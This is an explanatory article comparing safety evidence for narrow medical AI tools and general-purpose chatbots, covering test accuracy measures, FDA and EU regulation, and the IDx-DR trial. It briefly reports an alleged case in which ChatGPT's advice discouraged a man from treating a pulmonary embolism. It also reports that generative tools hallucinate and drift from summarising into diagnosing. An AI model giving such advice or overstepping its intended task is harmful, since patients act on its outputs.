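# Safety evidence for narrow, expert-supervised machine-learning tools and for general-purpose models

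## Narrow tools, general-purpose models and the basic measures of a test

Doctors and patients use two broad kinds of machine-learning software. A narrow tool does one defined task. It takes a limited kind of input, such as a mammogram, and returns one of a fixed set of outputs, such as a score for the likelihood of cancer. A general-purpose model, usually a large language model (software trained on vast amounts of text to produce text), can perform many tasks, which the user sets by writing a request. Many narrow tools work under expert supervision, meaning that a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. These differences matter for safety evidence because a test needs a known task, a known population and a correct answer to score the output against.

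### Two products side by side

The Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical makes Transpara, software that helps physicians read screening mammograms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared version 2.1.0 in November 2024, and the clearance file from the FDA (2024) details its limits. The software accepts two-dimensional mammograms and tomosynthesis exams, which show the breast in layers, taken on X-ray equipment from listed manufacturers. It marks suspicious calcium deposits and soft-tissue lesions, and scores each marked region from 1 to 100 and the whole exam from 1 to 10. Physicians qualified to read such exams may consult the marks before, during or after their own reading, but they should not base decisions about a patient's care solely on the software's analysis.

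ChatGPT has no comparable list of inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask it health questions, including questions about lab results, what a doctor meant, and exercise. Since July 2026, users in the United States have been able to connect their medical records. OpenAI encourages people to verify important information and to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider, but no clinician has to read an answer before the user acts on it.

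| Property | Transpara 2.1.0 | ChatGPT, consumer version |
|---|---|---|
| Range of inputs | Mammograms and tomosynthesis exams from compatible machines | Almost any question, plus records the user chooses to connect |
| Range of outputs | Marked regions and numerical scores | Free text on any subject |
| Who checks | A physician qualified to read the exam | The user, if anyone |
| Who sets the task | The maker | The user, with each request |

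ScreenPoint could collect mammograms from each kind of compatible machine, run its software on the images and count the errors. OpenAI can sample past conversations, but the next user may set a task that does not appear in any of them.

The outputs are also harder to bound. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its digital health advisory committee, describes earlier device software as generally reproducible. A generative model, which produces new text or images, can return different outputs for the same input, and some may contain false content that looks authentic (a "hallucination"). The FDA's example is a product meant to summarise a patient's conversation with a clinician. If the summary includes a diagnosis that nobody mentioned in the conversation, the product has gone from summarising to diagnosing. The maker may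 never have intended this, which makes it hard to confirm the limits of the product's intended use (the maker's statement of what the software is for).

### Narrow does not mean supervised

Narrowness is a property of the software, and supervision is a property of the working arrangement around it. Either can occur without the other.

Unsupervised narrow tools exist but are rare in US medicine. Keith Dreyer, a radiologist at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, said at the advisory committee's November 2024 meeting that all but one of about 900 AI devices for medical imaging required human oversight, according to the FDA's unedited transcript. A system would be narrow and unsupervised if it photographed a diabetic patient's retina and told a primary-care clinic whether to refer the patient, with no eye specialist reading the image.

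An expert can also supervise a general-purpose model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a version for US physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists whose licences a third party has verified. It drafts notes, referral letters and patient instructions for the clinician to review, and it answers clinical questions with citations. The clinician remains responsible for every care decision and should verify information "as appropriate", which leaves the clinician to judge which answers need checking. The range of requests is almost as wide as in the consumer product, but the person reading the answers is a licensed clinician.

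Without that reader, a wrong answer goes straight to the person it may harm. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) cites a March poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. It also describes a lawsuit that a Florida man filed against OpenAI in July, alleging that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and nearly killed him. This is an allegation about one case and gives no rate of harm, but it illustrates the kind of error that supervision should catch.

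Some uses fall between these cases. Dreyer considered an open query to a language model fairly high in risk, but thought the risk dropped considerably under four conditions: the instructions are fixed, the user can see the input data, the user is an expert in that kind of data, and someone monitors use. A radiologist who checks an AI-drafted report against the scan meets the second and third conditions, seeing the data and being an expert in it. Dreyer based this view on early experience at one organisation and gave no figures for how much the risk dropped.

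### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Some narrow tools give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a mammogram is suspicious. Scoring such a tool requires a reference standard, which is the best available determination of the truth about each case. ScreenPoint counted an exam as cancer when a biopsy had proved it, and most of the normal exams in its test had at least a year of normal follow-up.

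A good score can be worthless if the reference standard is poor. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that looks for inflammation around the root tips of teeth, criticizes studies that treat another reading of the same image as the truth. In one example it gives, the label caught only 27% of the disease that histopathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, would find. Software that matched this label perfectly would have a published accuracy of 100% but miss nearly three quarters of the disease.

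Comparing a test's results with a reference standard sorts cases into four groups: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). The three measures below use the counts in these groups.

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags: TP / (TP + FN).
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the tool leaves unflagged: TN / (TN + FP).
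- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease: TP / (TP + FP).

Sensitivity and specificity measure how likely a test result is given whether a person has the disease, whereas predictive value measures how likely the disease is given the result. Doctors and patients need the second measure when they have a result but don't know whether the disease is present. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* makes this point and notes that most evaluations of diagnostic tests still concentrate on sensitivity and specificity, partly because predictive value changes with prevalence, the share of the tested population that has the disease.

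Suppose 10,000 women attend screening, 0.5% of them have breast cancer, and the tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Of the 50 women with cancer, the tool flags 45 and misses 5. Of the 9,950 without it, the tool wrongly flags 5%, or about 498.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 498 | 543 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,452 | 9,457 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

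The positive predictive value is 45 / 543, or about 8%. Roughly eleven of every twelve alarms are false, from a tool whose two headline figures are 90% and 95%. A woman whom the tool does not flag has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of having cancer, against 1 in 200 before the test. In general, with sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and prevalence p,

PPV = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)).

Prevalence in a test set usually differs greatly from prevalence in a clinic. ScreenPoint tested Transpara on 10,207 exams, of which 1,350, or about 13%, showed cancer. The imaginary tool above would have a predictive value of about 73% on that set. Such enrichment is reasonable, because at a prevalence of 0.5% a tester would need about 270,000 exams to find 1,350 cancers. But the predictive value from an enriched set does not apply to screening.

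Sensitivity and specificity vary less from one setting to another, but they can still change. In theory they do not depend on prevalence, but this is true only if disease status alone affects the test result. The cancers in ScreenPoint's two-dimensional images had a median diameter of about 16 millimetres. A clinic that sees smaller cancers might get a lower sensitivity from the same software.

### Thresholds and the area under the curve

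Transpara returns a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which an exam counts as suspicious. A low threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. On two-dimensional mammograms, ScreenPoint measured a sensitivity of 97.4% at a specificity of 70%, and 80.8% at a specificity of 97%. Applied to the 10,000 women above, the lower threshold would find about 49 of the 50 cancers and raise 2,985 false alarms. The higher threshold would find about 40 and raise some 300 false alarms. Which is better depends on what happens to a flagged exam. A second look by a radiologist takes a minute or so, while a recall for biopsy is far more burdensome.

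A receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity at every threshold, showing the whole trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the curve in one number. *Externally validated models for first diagnosis and risk of progression* explains that the AUC equals the probability that the tool ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is therefore no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Transpara's AUC on two-dimensional mammograms was 0.960.

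The AUC is handy for comparing tools, but it leaves out a good deal. *A novel method for interrogating receiver operating characteristic curves* shows three curves of different shape with the same area, so two tools can have the same AUC while one of them finds many more cancers at the threshold a clinic intends to use. The AUC also contains no information about prevalence, so nobody can calculate the share of false alarms from it.

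All these measures require a question with a right answer. A tester can use them on a general-purpose model by asking it one fixed question, such as whether a described patient needs emergency care, but a good score on that question would be little evidence of how well the model explains doctors' notes. The measures do not apply to a request to explain a note, because it has many acceptable answers. For such requests, OpenAI has physicians write rubrics, which list what a strong response should do, and scores the model's answers against them.

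### From accuracy to decisions and outcomes

Accuracy is the lowest of three levels of evidence. The middle level is the effect on the expert's decision, and the highest is the effect on patient outcomes, the things that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or disability. This scheme condenses the six levels that Fryback and Thornbury set out in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991): technical quality, diagnostic accuracy, the physician's diagnostic thinking, the plan for managing the patient, patient outcomes, and costs and benefits to society. They argued that success at each level is necessary but not sufficient for success at the levels above it.

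*Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) adapted the six levels to AI software. A standalone test measures the accuracy of the software on its own. A reader study, in which experts judge the same cases with and without the tool, measures how the tool affects their thinking.

Transpara has had both kinds of test. Innolitics' *K193229* (2020) summarises, from FDA data, a reader study of an earlier version in which 18 radiologists read 240 tomosynthesis exams. Their average AUC, the chance of ranking a random cancer above a random non-cancer, was 0.833 without the software and 0.863 with it. The gain is real but modest. Nobody could have calculated it from the software's own accuracy, because a radiologist may already have seen the cancer that the software marks, may dismiss a correct mark after a run of false ones, or may accept a wrong one.

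Even an expert who believes an accurate result may have no reason to act differently. The National Academies' *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* gives the example of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism who cannot have the definitive test because they are allergic to its contrast agent. Many physicians would give such a patient blood thinners at a probability of embolism as low as 5 to 10%. A test that lowered the probability from 60% to 20% would be informative, but these physicians would still give the blood thinners.

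A changed decision helps only if the new course of action is better for the patient. The National Academies hold that a test should not have been done if the patient will not benefit, even if it altered the treatment. In breast screening, a tool might lead radiologists to find more slow-growing cancers that would never have caused symptoms. More women would then have surgery, with no lives saved. To learn whether patients benefit, researchers have to follow them, as they did in the MASAI mammography trial in Sweden. The setting also matters, and the National Academies distinguish efficacy, the benefit under ideal conditions, from effectiveness, the benefit in ordinary practice. A chatbot for the public differs at the middle level, because the decision it influences is usually the patient's own.

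### Three US routes to market

The law does not require evidence at all three levels for every product. In the United States a maker of device software has three main routes to market, and the FDA assigns them largely by risk. Under 510(k) clearance, for low-to-moderate risk, the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, its predicate, in intended use, technology and, where needed, tested performance. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes this standard as comparative. Transpara 2.1.0, for example, had Transpara 1.7.2 as its predicate, and ScreenPoint compared the two with standalone tests. The De Novo route is for devices of low-to-moderate risk that have no predicate, and the maker must show that regulatory controls short of full approval give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Premarket approval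 is for high-risk devices, and the maker must demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on comparison to an earlier product. According to the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, premarket approval requires clinical evidence, while only some 510(k) and De Novo submissions do. A cleared device may therefore have reached the market without any study of its effect on experts' decisions or patients' health. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that most of the roughly 1,450 AI-enabled devices on the US market came through 510(k). As of June 2026, the Service knew of no generative device that the FDA had authorised by any route.

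## Stating what the software is for and which rules apply

All three US routes begin with the maker's statement of intended use. The tests also depend on this statement, because a tester has to know whose images to collect, who will read them and what that reader will do with the output.

### Writing the statement for a narrow tool

Imagine a product for breast screening whose maker writes the following:

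"The software marks regions suspicious for cancer on two-dimensional screening mammograms of women aged 40 to 74 who have no symptoms and no breast implants. Radiologists in screening centres first read the exam themselves, then look at the marks and decide whether to recall the woman."

The statement has six elements, each of which settles something about the test.

| Element | In this statement | What it settles |
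|---|---|---|
| Population | Women aged 40 to 74 without symptoms or implants | Whose exams the maker collects, and the prevalence for calculating predictive value |
| Input | Two-dimensional screening mammograms | Which machines and image formats the test set must include |
| Output | Marked regions | What counts as a hit: the mark must lie on the cancer, not just somewhere in the same breast |
| User | Radiologists | Who takes part in the reader study |
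| Setting | Screening centres | The usual practice that the maker compares the software with |
| Role in the decision | A second look after the radiologist's own reading | The order of events in the reader study |

Changing one element can call for a different test. Suppose the maker decides that the software should set aside the least suspicious exams and that no radiologist should read them. The women, images and algorithm are the same, but a study of radiologists reading with the software would no longer help, because nobody reads those exams. The maker would have to show how many cancers are among them. With the accuracy that ScreenPoint measured for Transpara at its lower threshold, the software would set aside about 6,970 of every 10,000 screening exams, and one or two of these would show cancer. Radiologists might have missed the same cancers, so the maker would also need a comparison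 with ordinary reading.

Exclusions also limit the evidence. The maker of the imaginary product does not have to test it on women with implants, and a centre that used it on them anyway would not know how accurate it was for them.

### Trying the same for a general-purpose model

The maker of a consumer chatbot could try to write a statement with the same six elements: "The software replies to questions on any subject, which anyone may ask in words or pictures, and the user decides what to do with the reply." This is accurate, but it gives testers almost no basis for designing a test.

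The maker of a general-purpose model can specify the format of the input and output but not their content, so nobody can prepare a reference standard in advance. The maker also doesn't know which patients the model will be used for, since the person typing may be asking about a child or a parent, and may not mention a pregnancy or kidney disease that changes the right answer. The maker can specify the users more easily by restricting access, as OpenAI does by limiting ChatGPT for Clinicians to people with verified licences. The setting is still unknown, because a clinician may use the product on a ward, in a clinic or at home.

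The software's role in the decision is the hardest element to state, because it can change within one conversation. A chatbot may explain what a potassium test measures, then tell the user that their result is high, then advise them to go to hospital. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the FDA believes later changes to the model, its instructions or its safeguards also make intended use harder to limit.

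A maker might instead state what the product is not for, such as diagnosis or treatment. A tester could then exclude those uses but would still not know which uses to test. The statement may not settle the product's legal position either, because a federal rule, 21 CFR 801.4, allows the FDA to infer a device's intended use from the maker's claims, the product's design and how the maker distributes it. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the FDA to judge generative products by substance and context, and advises companies to check whether a tool they market as purely informational in fact directs people towards an action.

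The more promising approach is to build a narrower product on top of the general model. The statement "The software drafts a discharge summary from the hospital record of an adult surgical patient, for the discharging doctor to correct and sign" has all six elements. The maker can collect such records, have doctors write or check reference summaries, and count the omissions and invented facts in the software's drafts. The difficulty is then keeping the software to this task and preventing it from diagnosing.

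Even a well-defined generative product needs acceptance criteria, which device makers normally derive from design inputs, the written requirements that a product has to meet. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, criticises the FDA for inviting comment on how to test generative devices without discussing how a maker should write those requirements when outputs vary. Lenz thinks this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk or test methods. The criticism seems right, because a tester cannot apply a requirement such as "an acceptable summary" until someone defines which omissions matter.

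### The FDA judges functions and finished products

In its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (18 August 2026), the FDA starts from the position that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", as quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Whether the FDA regulates a piece of software therefore depends on its function, meaning what it does for a medical purpose. The same language model could schedule appointments in one product, which is not a device function, and recommend insulin doses in another, which is. If a product has both kinds of function, the FDA reviews the device function.

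The test applies to the product as deployed, including its model version, instructions, connected data, limits and interface. According to the law firm WSGR, a score for the underlying model alone is unlikely to be enough, because the maker's instructions, the documents the software retrieves, the safeguards and the screen design can all alter performance. A model that gives the correct dose of a drug when tested alone may give a wrong one if the product retrieves an outdated leaflet. A maker can also use a broad model in a tightly limited product. One example is UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 and which, according to Innolitics, runs a fixed protocol beneath the conversation.

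A product's maker often knows little about the model it has bought from another company. The FDA therefore asks whether model developers would voluntarily file confidential information that product makers could refer to in their own applications. Innolitics lists the proposed contents, which include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and a commitment to give notice of updates. Such a file would not authorise the model for any use. The FDA concedes that developers have limited incentive to disclose this information.

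### The two-axis risk grid

The discussion paper proposes to assess each generative function on two axes. The horizontal axis measures how independently the software acts, and has four positions:

- Non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event.
- Action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- Action under a health professional's supervision, where the software assigns a diagnosis, prescribes a drug or starts a set of clinical orders and a professional oversees it.
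- Fully autonomous action, where nobody does.

The vertical axis measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low, while advice on whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department or how to adjust a long-acting insulin dose is high, even though the software only supplies information in each case. Similarly, software that independently prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would carry less risk than software that independently started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, where a mistake can cause fatal bleeding.

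A function's position on the grid can depend on who uses it. Patients may be less able than professionals to notice a wrong answer, and generalists less able than specialists, so the same output can carry more risk with a different reader. The FDA is also considering a higher position for measurements and processed signals, because users often cannot check them. Conversations need particular care because they may begin with general information and become directive after several turns. Adding a line such as "talk to your doctor" may not make the output less directive. Crowell & Moring says the agency is still considering the line's effect, whereas Innolitics reads the paper as already holding that it makes no difference to directive output. Excessive caution also counts as an error, because a tool that sends everyone to the emergency department causes harm.

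Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this reading, more independence means less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to reach the patient. But the probability of harm also depends on how often the software is wrong, which the grid does not include and nobody knows before testing. A reliable autonomous function could do less harm than an unreliable one that only advises. The grid is therefore a way to decide how much evidence to demand, and a low position on it is not evidence that a product works.

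The grid also does not settle a product's legal position. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that a developer cannot use the grid to find out whether a function is a device, what testing the FDA would expect at each position, or how the positions correspond to the existing device classes I, II and III.

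The FDA states that the paper is not draft or final guidance, does not propose policy changes or communicate expectations for future applications, and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for these ideas. The same applies to the paper's proposals for testing generative devices before release and monitoring them afterwards. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks the FDA not to call software a "device" if it falls outside the legal definition.

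Formal rules may take a long time. Covington points to the FDA's earlier work on AI devices, which produced a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and key guidance some years later. Meanwhile, the agency made policy through decisions on individual products.

### The US exemption for clinical decision support

Much software for doctors never reaches that grid, because Congress has excluded it from the definition of a device. The exclusion covers some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives health professionals information or recommendations for decisions about a patient. It dates from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the law's four criteria, all of which a function must meet:

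1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, about a patient or in general, such as clinical guidelines.
3. The maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
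4. The maker intends it to let that professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The first two criteria concern inputs. Software can use a radiologist's written report of a suspicious lesion and still meet them, but software that analyses the mammogram itself is a device. An ordinary photograph counts as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. Repeated measurements count as a pattern, so readings from a continuous glucose monitor are not medical information, although a single laboratory blood glucose result is. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum and gives examples instead of a numerical cut-off. In one example, it treats software that examines five consecutive intervals between heartbeats as a device.

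Whether software meets the recommendation criterion depends on the wording of its output and the audience. A list of treatments, even a ranked one, supports a professional's judgement, but a specific directive replaces it. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device, although under other policies the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

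For the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker state the software's purpose, intended user and patient population, identify its inputs, and describe in plain language how it works and how it performed in validation. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. A maker may meet the criterion in another way. Software for urgent decisions does not meet it, because the professional lacks enough time to review the output. The FDA's reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own judgement would have been right, which it says grows stronger under time pressure.

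In one of the FDA's examples, a product suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the written findings and the rest of the patient's record. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and clearly states its purpose, user and population. The FDA still considers it a device because the maker does not adequately disclose which facts in the record the software uses, how the cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity, or which variables led to a recommendation. More training cases would not change this, because the criterion concerns whether a doctor can examine the reasoning and sets no minimum accuracy.

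### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January to remove a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. The main change concerns software that gives one recommendation. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the 2022 version treated software as a device if it offered a single output instead of a list of options. The revision removed that language, and the FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria. This means the agency does not plan to enforce the device rules, even though the software may still legally be a device.

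In the new examples, the FDA would exercise discretion for software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not for software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software may assign a patient with chronic low back pain to a single course of care for a professional to review, but not a patient with acute back pain after an injury. Software may also turn a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, but it may not produce the findings from the image.

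Lawyers place different emphasis on the size of the change. FDA Law Blog considers it perhaps the most significant in the document but a bit confusing, since under both versions a specific output or directive also fails the recommendation criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift, because much of the earlier policy remains. A practical problem is that the maker must first judge whether only one option is appropriate. This is manageable for a tool that answers one question covered by a settled guideline, but the maker of a model that answers thousands of different questions would have to make that judgment for each one.

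### A narrow device and a broad adviser

The FDA's examples give the following results.

| Software function | Position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights abnormalities in a scan and grades their severity | Device | Analyses an image |
| Ranks treatments for glaucoma from the diagnosis in the record | Exempt, if the doctor can review the basis | Written information and a list of options |
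| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and recent history | Enforcement discretion, if only one is appropriate | Single recommendation to a professional |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis from the patient's record | Device | Specific and urgent |
| Calculates an insulin dose for a diabetic patient | Device | The user is a patient |

None of the four criteria concerns how broad the software's scope is. Software that only marks calcium deposits on mammograms is a device. A language model that answers doctors' written questions across all of medicine may be exempt if its maker intends it for professionals, confines it to suitable written information and lets them review the basis for its recommendations. The maker of an exempt product needs no FDA clearance and sends the agency no test results before release, so a narrow product can face stricter evidence requirements than a broad one.

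The rationale for this fits some products better than others. A doctor can check a recommended drug against the guideline that the software cites, but cannot redo a genetic analysis from the raw signal. However, a radiologist can look at a marked region on a mammogram and judge it, yet the software that marked it is still regulated as a device. The FDA also notes that it has long regulated products that analyse images and signals as devices, so the boundary is partly historical.

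A general-purpose model that advises doctors could easily lose its exemption. If the maker invites doctors to attach a heart tracing, or to ask what to do about a patient who is deteriorating, those functions fall outside the criteria. The maker would also have difficulty disclosing the basis of an answer. The FDA recommends describing the underlying data well enough for a professional to judge whether they represent the patient at hand, which is hardly possible for a model trained on vast amounts of text. The maker can add citations to each answer, but a cited source may support a statement without having led the model to produce it. Citations might still be enough, since the FDA accepts alternative approaches, but this remains uncertain.

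A tool might meet the criteria for the decision-support exemption in its first reply but be directing the doctor by its tenth. The FDA's discussion paper does not resolve this. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper leaves the policy on decision support unchanged. Both the paper and the policy consider whether a user knows enough to evaluate an output, but the paper's grid does not match the exemption exactly.

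### Device law and the AI Act in Europe

European device law also starts from the maker's stated purpose, as given in the label, instructions and promotional material, but it has no equivalent of the US exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. In *Snitem*, a 2017 case about French prescribing software, the EU's Court of Justice held that a program is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The FDA, by contrast, lists alerts for drug interactions and allergies among its examples of exempt functions.

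The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration in health. In all these classes, a notified body (an independent certification organisation) must assess the maker's evidence. A text-based advice tool that its maker intends for treatment decisions would therefore normally need outside assessment in the EU, even if exempt in the United States.

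The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, control of data quality and human oversight. AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body. Annex III of the Act also lists high-risk uses, including the triage of emergency patients. These duties do not yet apply. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation delayed the date for the Annex III uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the amendments are more cosmetic than real and have mainly given Brussels more time. Until the new dates, makers of medical software still have to meet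 the device rules.

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models themselves, which the FDA does not. The Act defines them as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. These criteria are only indicative, so a model that meets them may still be excluded if its abilities are too narrow, and one that doesn't may be included if they are broad enough.

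The Commission's examples show that computing power alone does not make a model general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 operations solely to transcribe speech uses ten times the threshold amount and produces language, but it does not count as general-purpose because it performs only a narrow set of tasks. The same applies to large models for playing chess or modelling the weather. A mammography model would likewise be narrow, however much computing power its developer used to train it.

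Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models and give information to companies that build products on them. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must also evaluate it and reduce such risks. These duties apply whatever the model is eventually used for. A company that builds a diagnostic product on the model must still provide clinical evidence that the product works for its stated purpose.

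### A comparison from aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limits its machine-learning guidance by how a system learns and how much control a human keeps. Its concept paper of March 2024 covers supervised learning, where developers train a model on labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, where the model finds patterns in unlabelled data. It excludes reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions, and systems that keep learning in service, so the model must stay fixed after approval. EASA also distinguishes three levels of human control. At Level 1 the software assists a person, for example by suggesting a route to a pilot. At Level 2 the person and the software work as a team, and the software may make and act on some decisions, but the person can still override it. Level 3 covers more autonomous systems, for which the paper provides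 no guidance. EASA chose to develop its guidance for Levels 1 and 2 first, whereas the FDA's grid includes fully autonomous software and would call for more evidence for it.

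## Measuring a narrow tool's accuracy on its own

Once a maker has settled what its software is for, it can measure how often the software is right, usually starting with a standalone test. The arithmetic is simple. Most of the difficulty lies in the choices the maker has to make before the test begins.

### The steps in order

For the imaginary product that marks suspicious regions on mammograms, a sound test would go like this:

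1. The maker freezes the software version and the threshold above which a region gets a mark. If engineers keep adjusting either one, the results no longer describe the product that clinics will receive.
2. The maker chooses a reference standard, such as the biopsies and follow-up that ScreenPoint used. Whoever judges the true status of a case should do so without seeing the software's output.
3. Testers draw cases from the population in the intended-use statement. Ideally they take every eligible woman who attends certain screening centres in a certain period, because hand-picked exams tend to leave out the ambiguous ones.
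4. The maker writes down the sensitivity and specificity that will count as a pass, and the statistical test for deciding it, before anyone sees a result.
5. Testers check that no woman in the test set also contributed exams to the training data. Software can partly memorise its training cases, so it scores too well on patients it has already processed.
6. Testers report accuracy for subgroups as well as overall. An average sensitivity of 90% could mean 95% for four-fifths of the cancers and 70% for the rest, perhaps those in dense breasts.
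7. Researchers repeat the test at sites that took no part in development. This is external validation.

The pass marks are judgments based on how much harm each kind of error does and how well clinics manage without the software.

### How many cases a test needs

A sensitivity from a test is an estimate, and its precision depends on how many people with the disease took part. To estimate a sensitivity Se to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

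n = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / d²

people with the disease. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138. If 0.5% of women at screening have breast cancer, a tester would have to enrol roughly 28,000 consecutive women to find 138 cancers. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would take four times as many cancers, and about 111,000 women.

The same 28,000 women would give a much more precise estimate of specificity, with a margin of about a quarter of a point either way if specificity were 95%. Sensitivity within subgroups is harder to estimate. If 20 of the 138 cancers were in very dense breasts, the margin for that group would be about 13 points either way, so a serious weakness there could easily go unnoticed.

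Few developers can follow 28,000 women for a year, so most enrich the sample by adding people who have the disease or are likely to have it. Enrichment makes predictive values too high for ordinary screening, and it can also distort sensitivity and specificity. Cancers from a hospital's treatment records include many that women noticed as lumps, which are usually larger and easier to detect than cancers found at screening. Healthy people recruited for their high risk may have other abnormalities that cause false alarms, which would make specificity look worse than it is. A developer can reduce these distortions by enriching with cases from the same screening centres and planning a statistical correction in advance.

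### IDx-DR, a tool with no specialist behind it

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. IDx-DR analyses photographs of the retina and reports whether a patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, the stage at which an eye specialist should examine them. It works in primary care without a specialist reading the photographs. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in April 2018, based partly on the trial described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the agency authorised in any field of medicine.

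A radiologist using Transpara may notice a cancer that the software missed, although automation bias makes this safeguard imperfect. With IDx-DR, nobody checks the image after the software, so a patient could go home untreated because of a blurred photograph or a missed haemorrhage. The evidence therefore had to cover the camera and the operator as well as the software, and IDx, the company behind IDx-DR, tested all three together on new patients in ordinary clinics.

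Between January and July 2017, ten US primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the cameras after four hours of training. They took two pictures of each eye, and the software checked the quality within seconds. After three failed attempts, they dilated the patient's pupils and tried up to three more times. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company from accessing the software, images or results until the data were final.

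The reference standard relied on much more extensive imaging than the software did. Certified photographers used a different camera to take stereoscopic pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina, and also took scans that measure retinal thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin then graded the photographs by majority vote, without knowing the software's output.

The statisticians planned for 149 people with the disease and 682 without. Partway through, the clinics began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough people with the disease. The protocol allowed this and included a correction to specificity to account for it.

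| Measure | Target | Level the trial had to rule out | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) |

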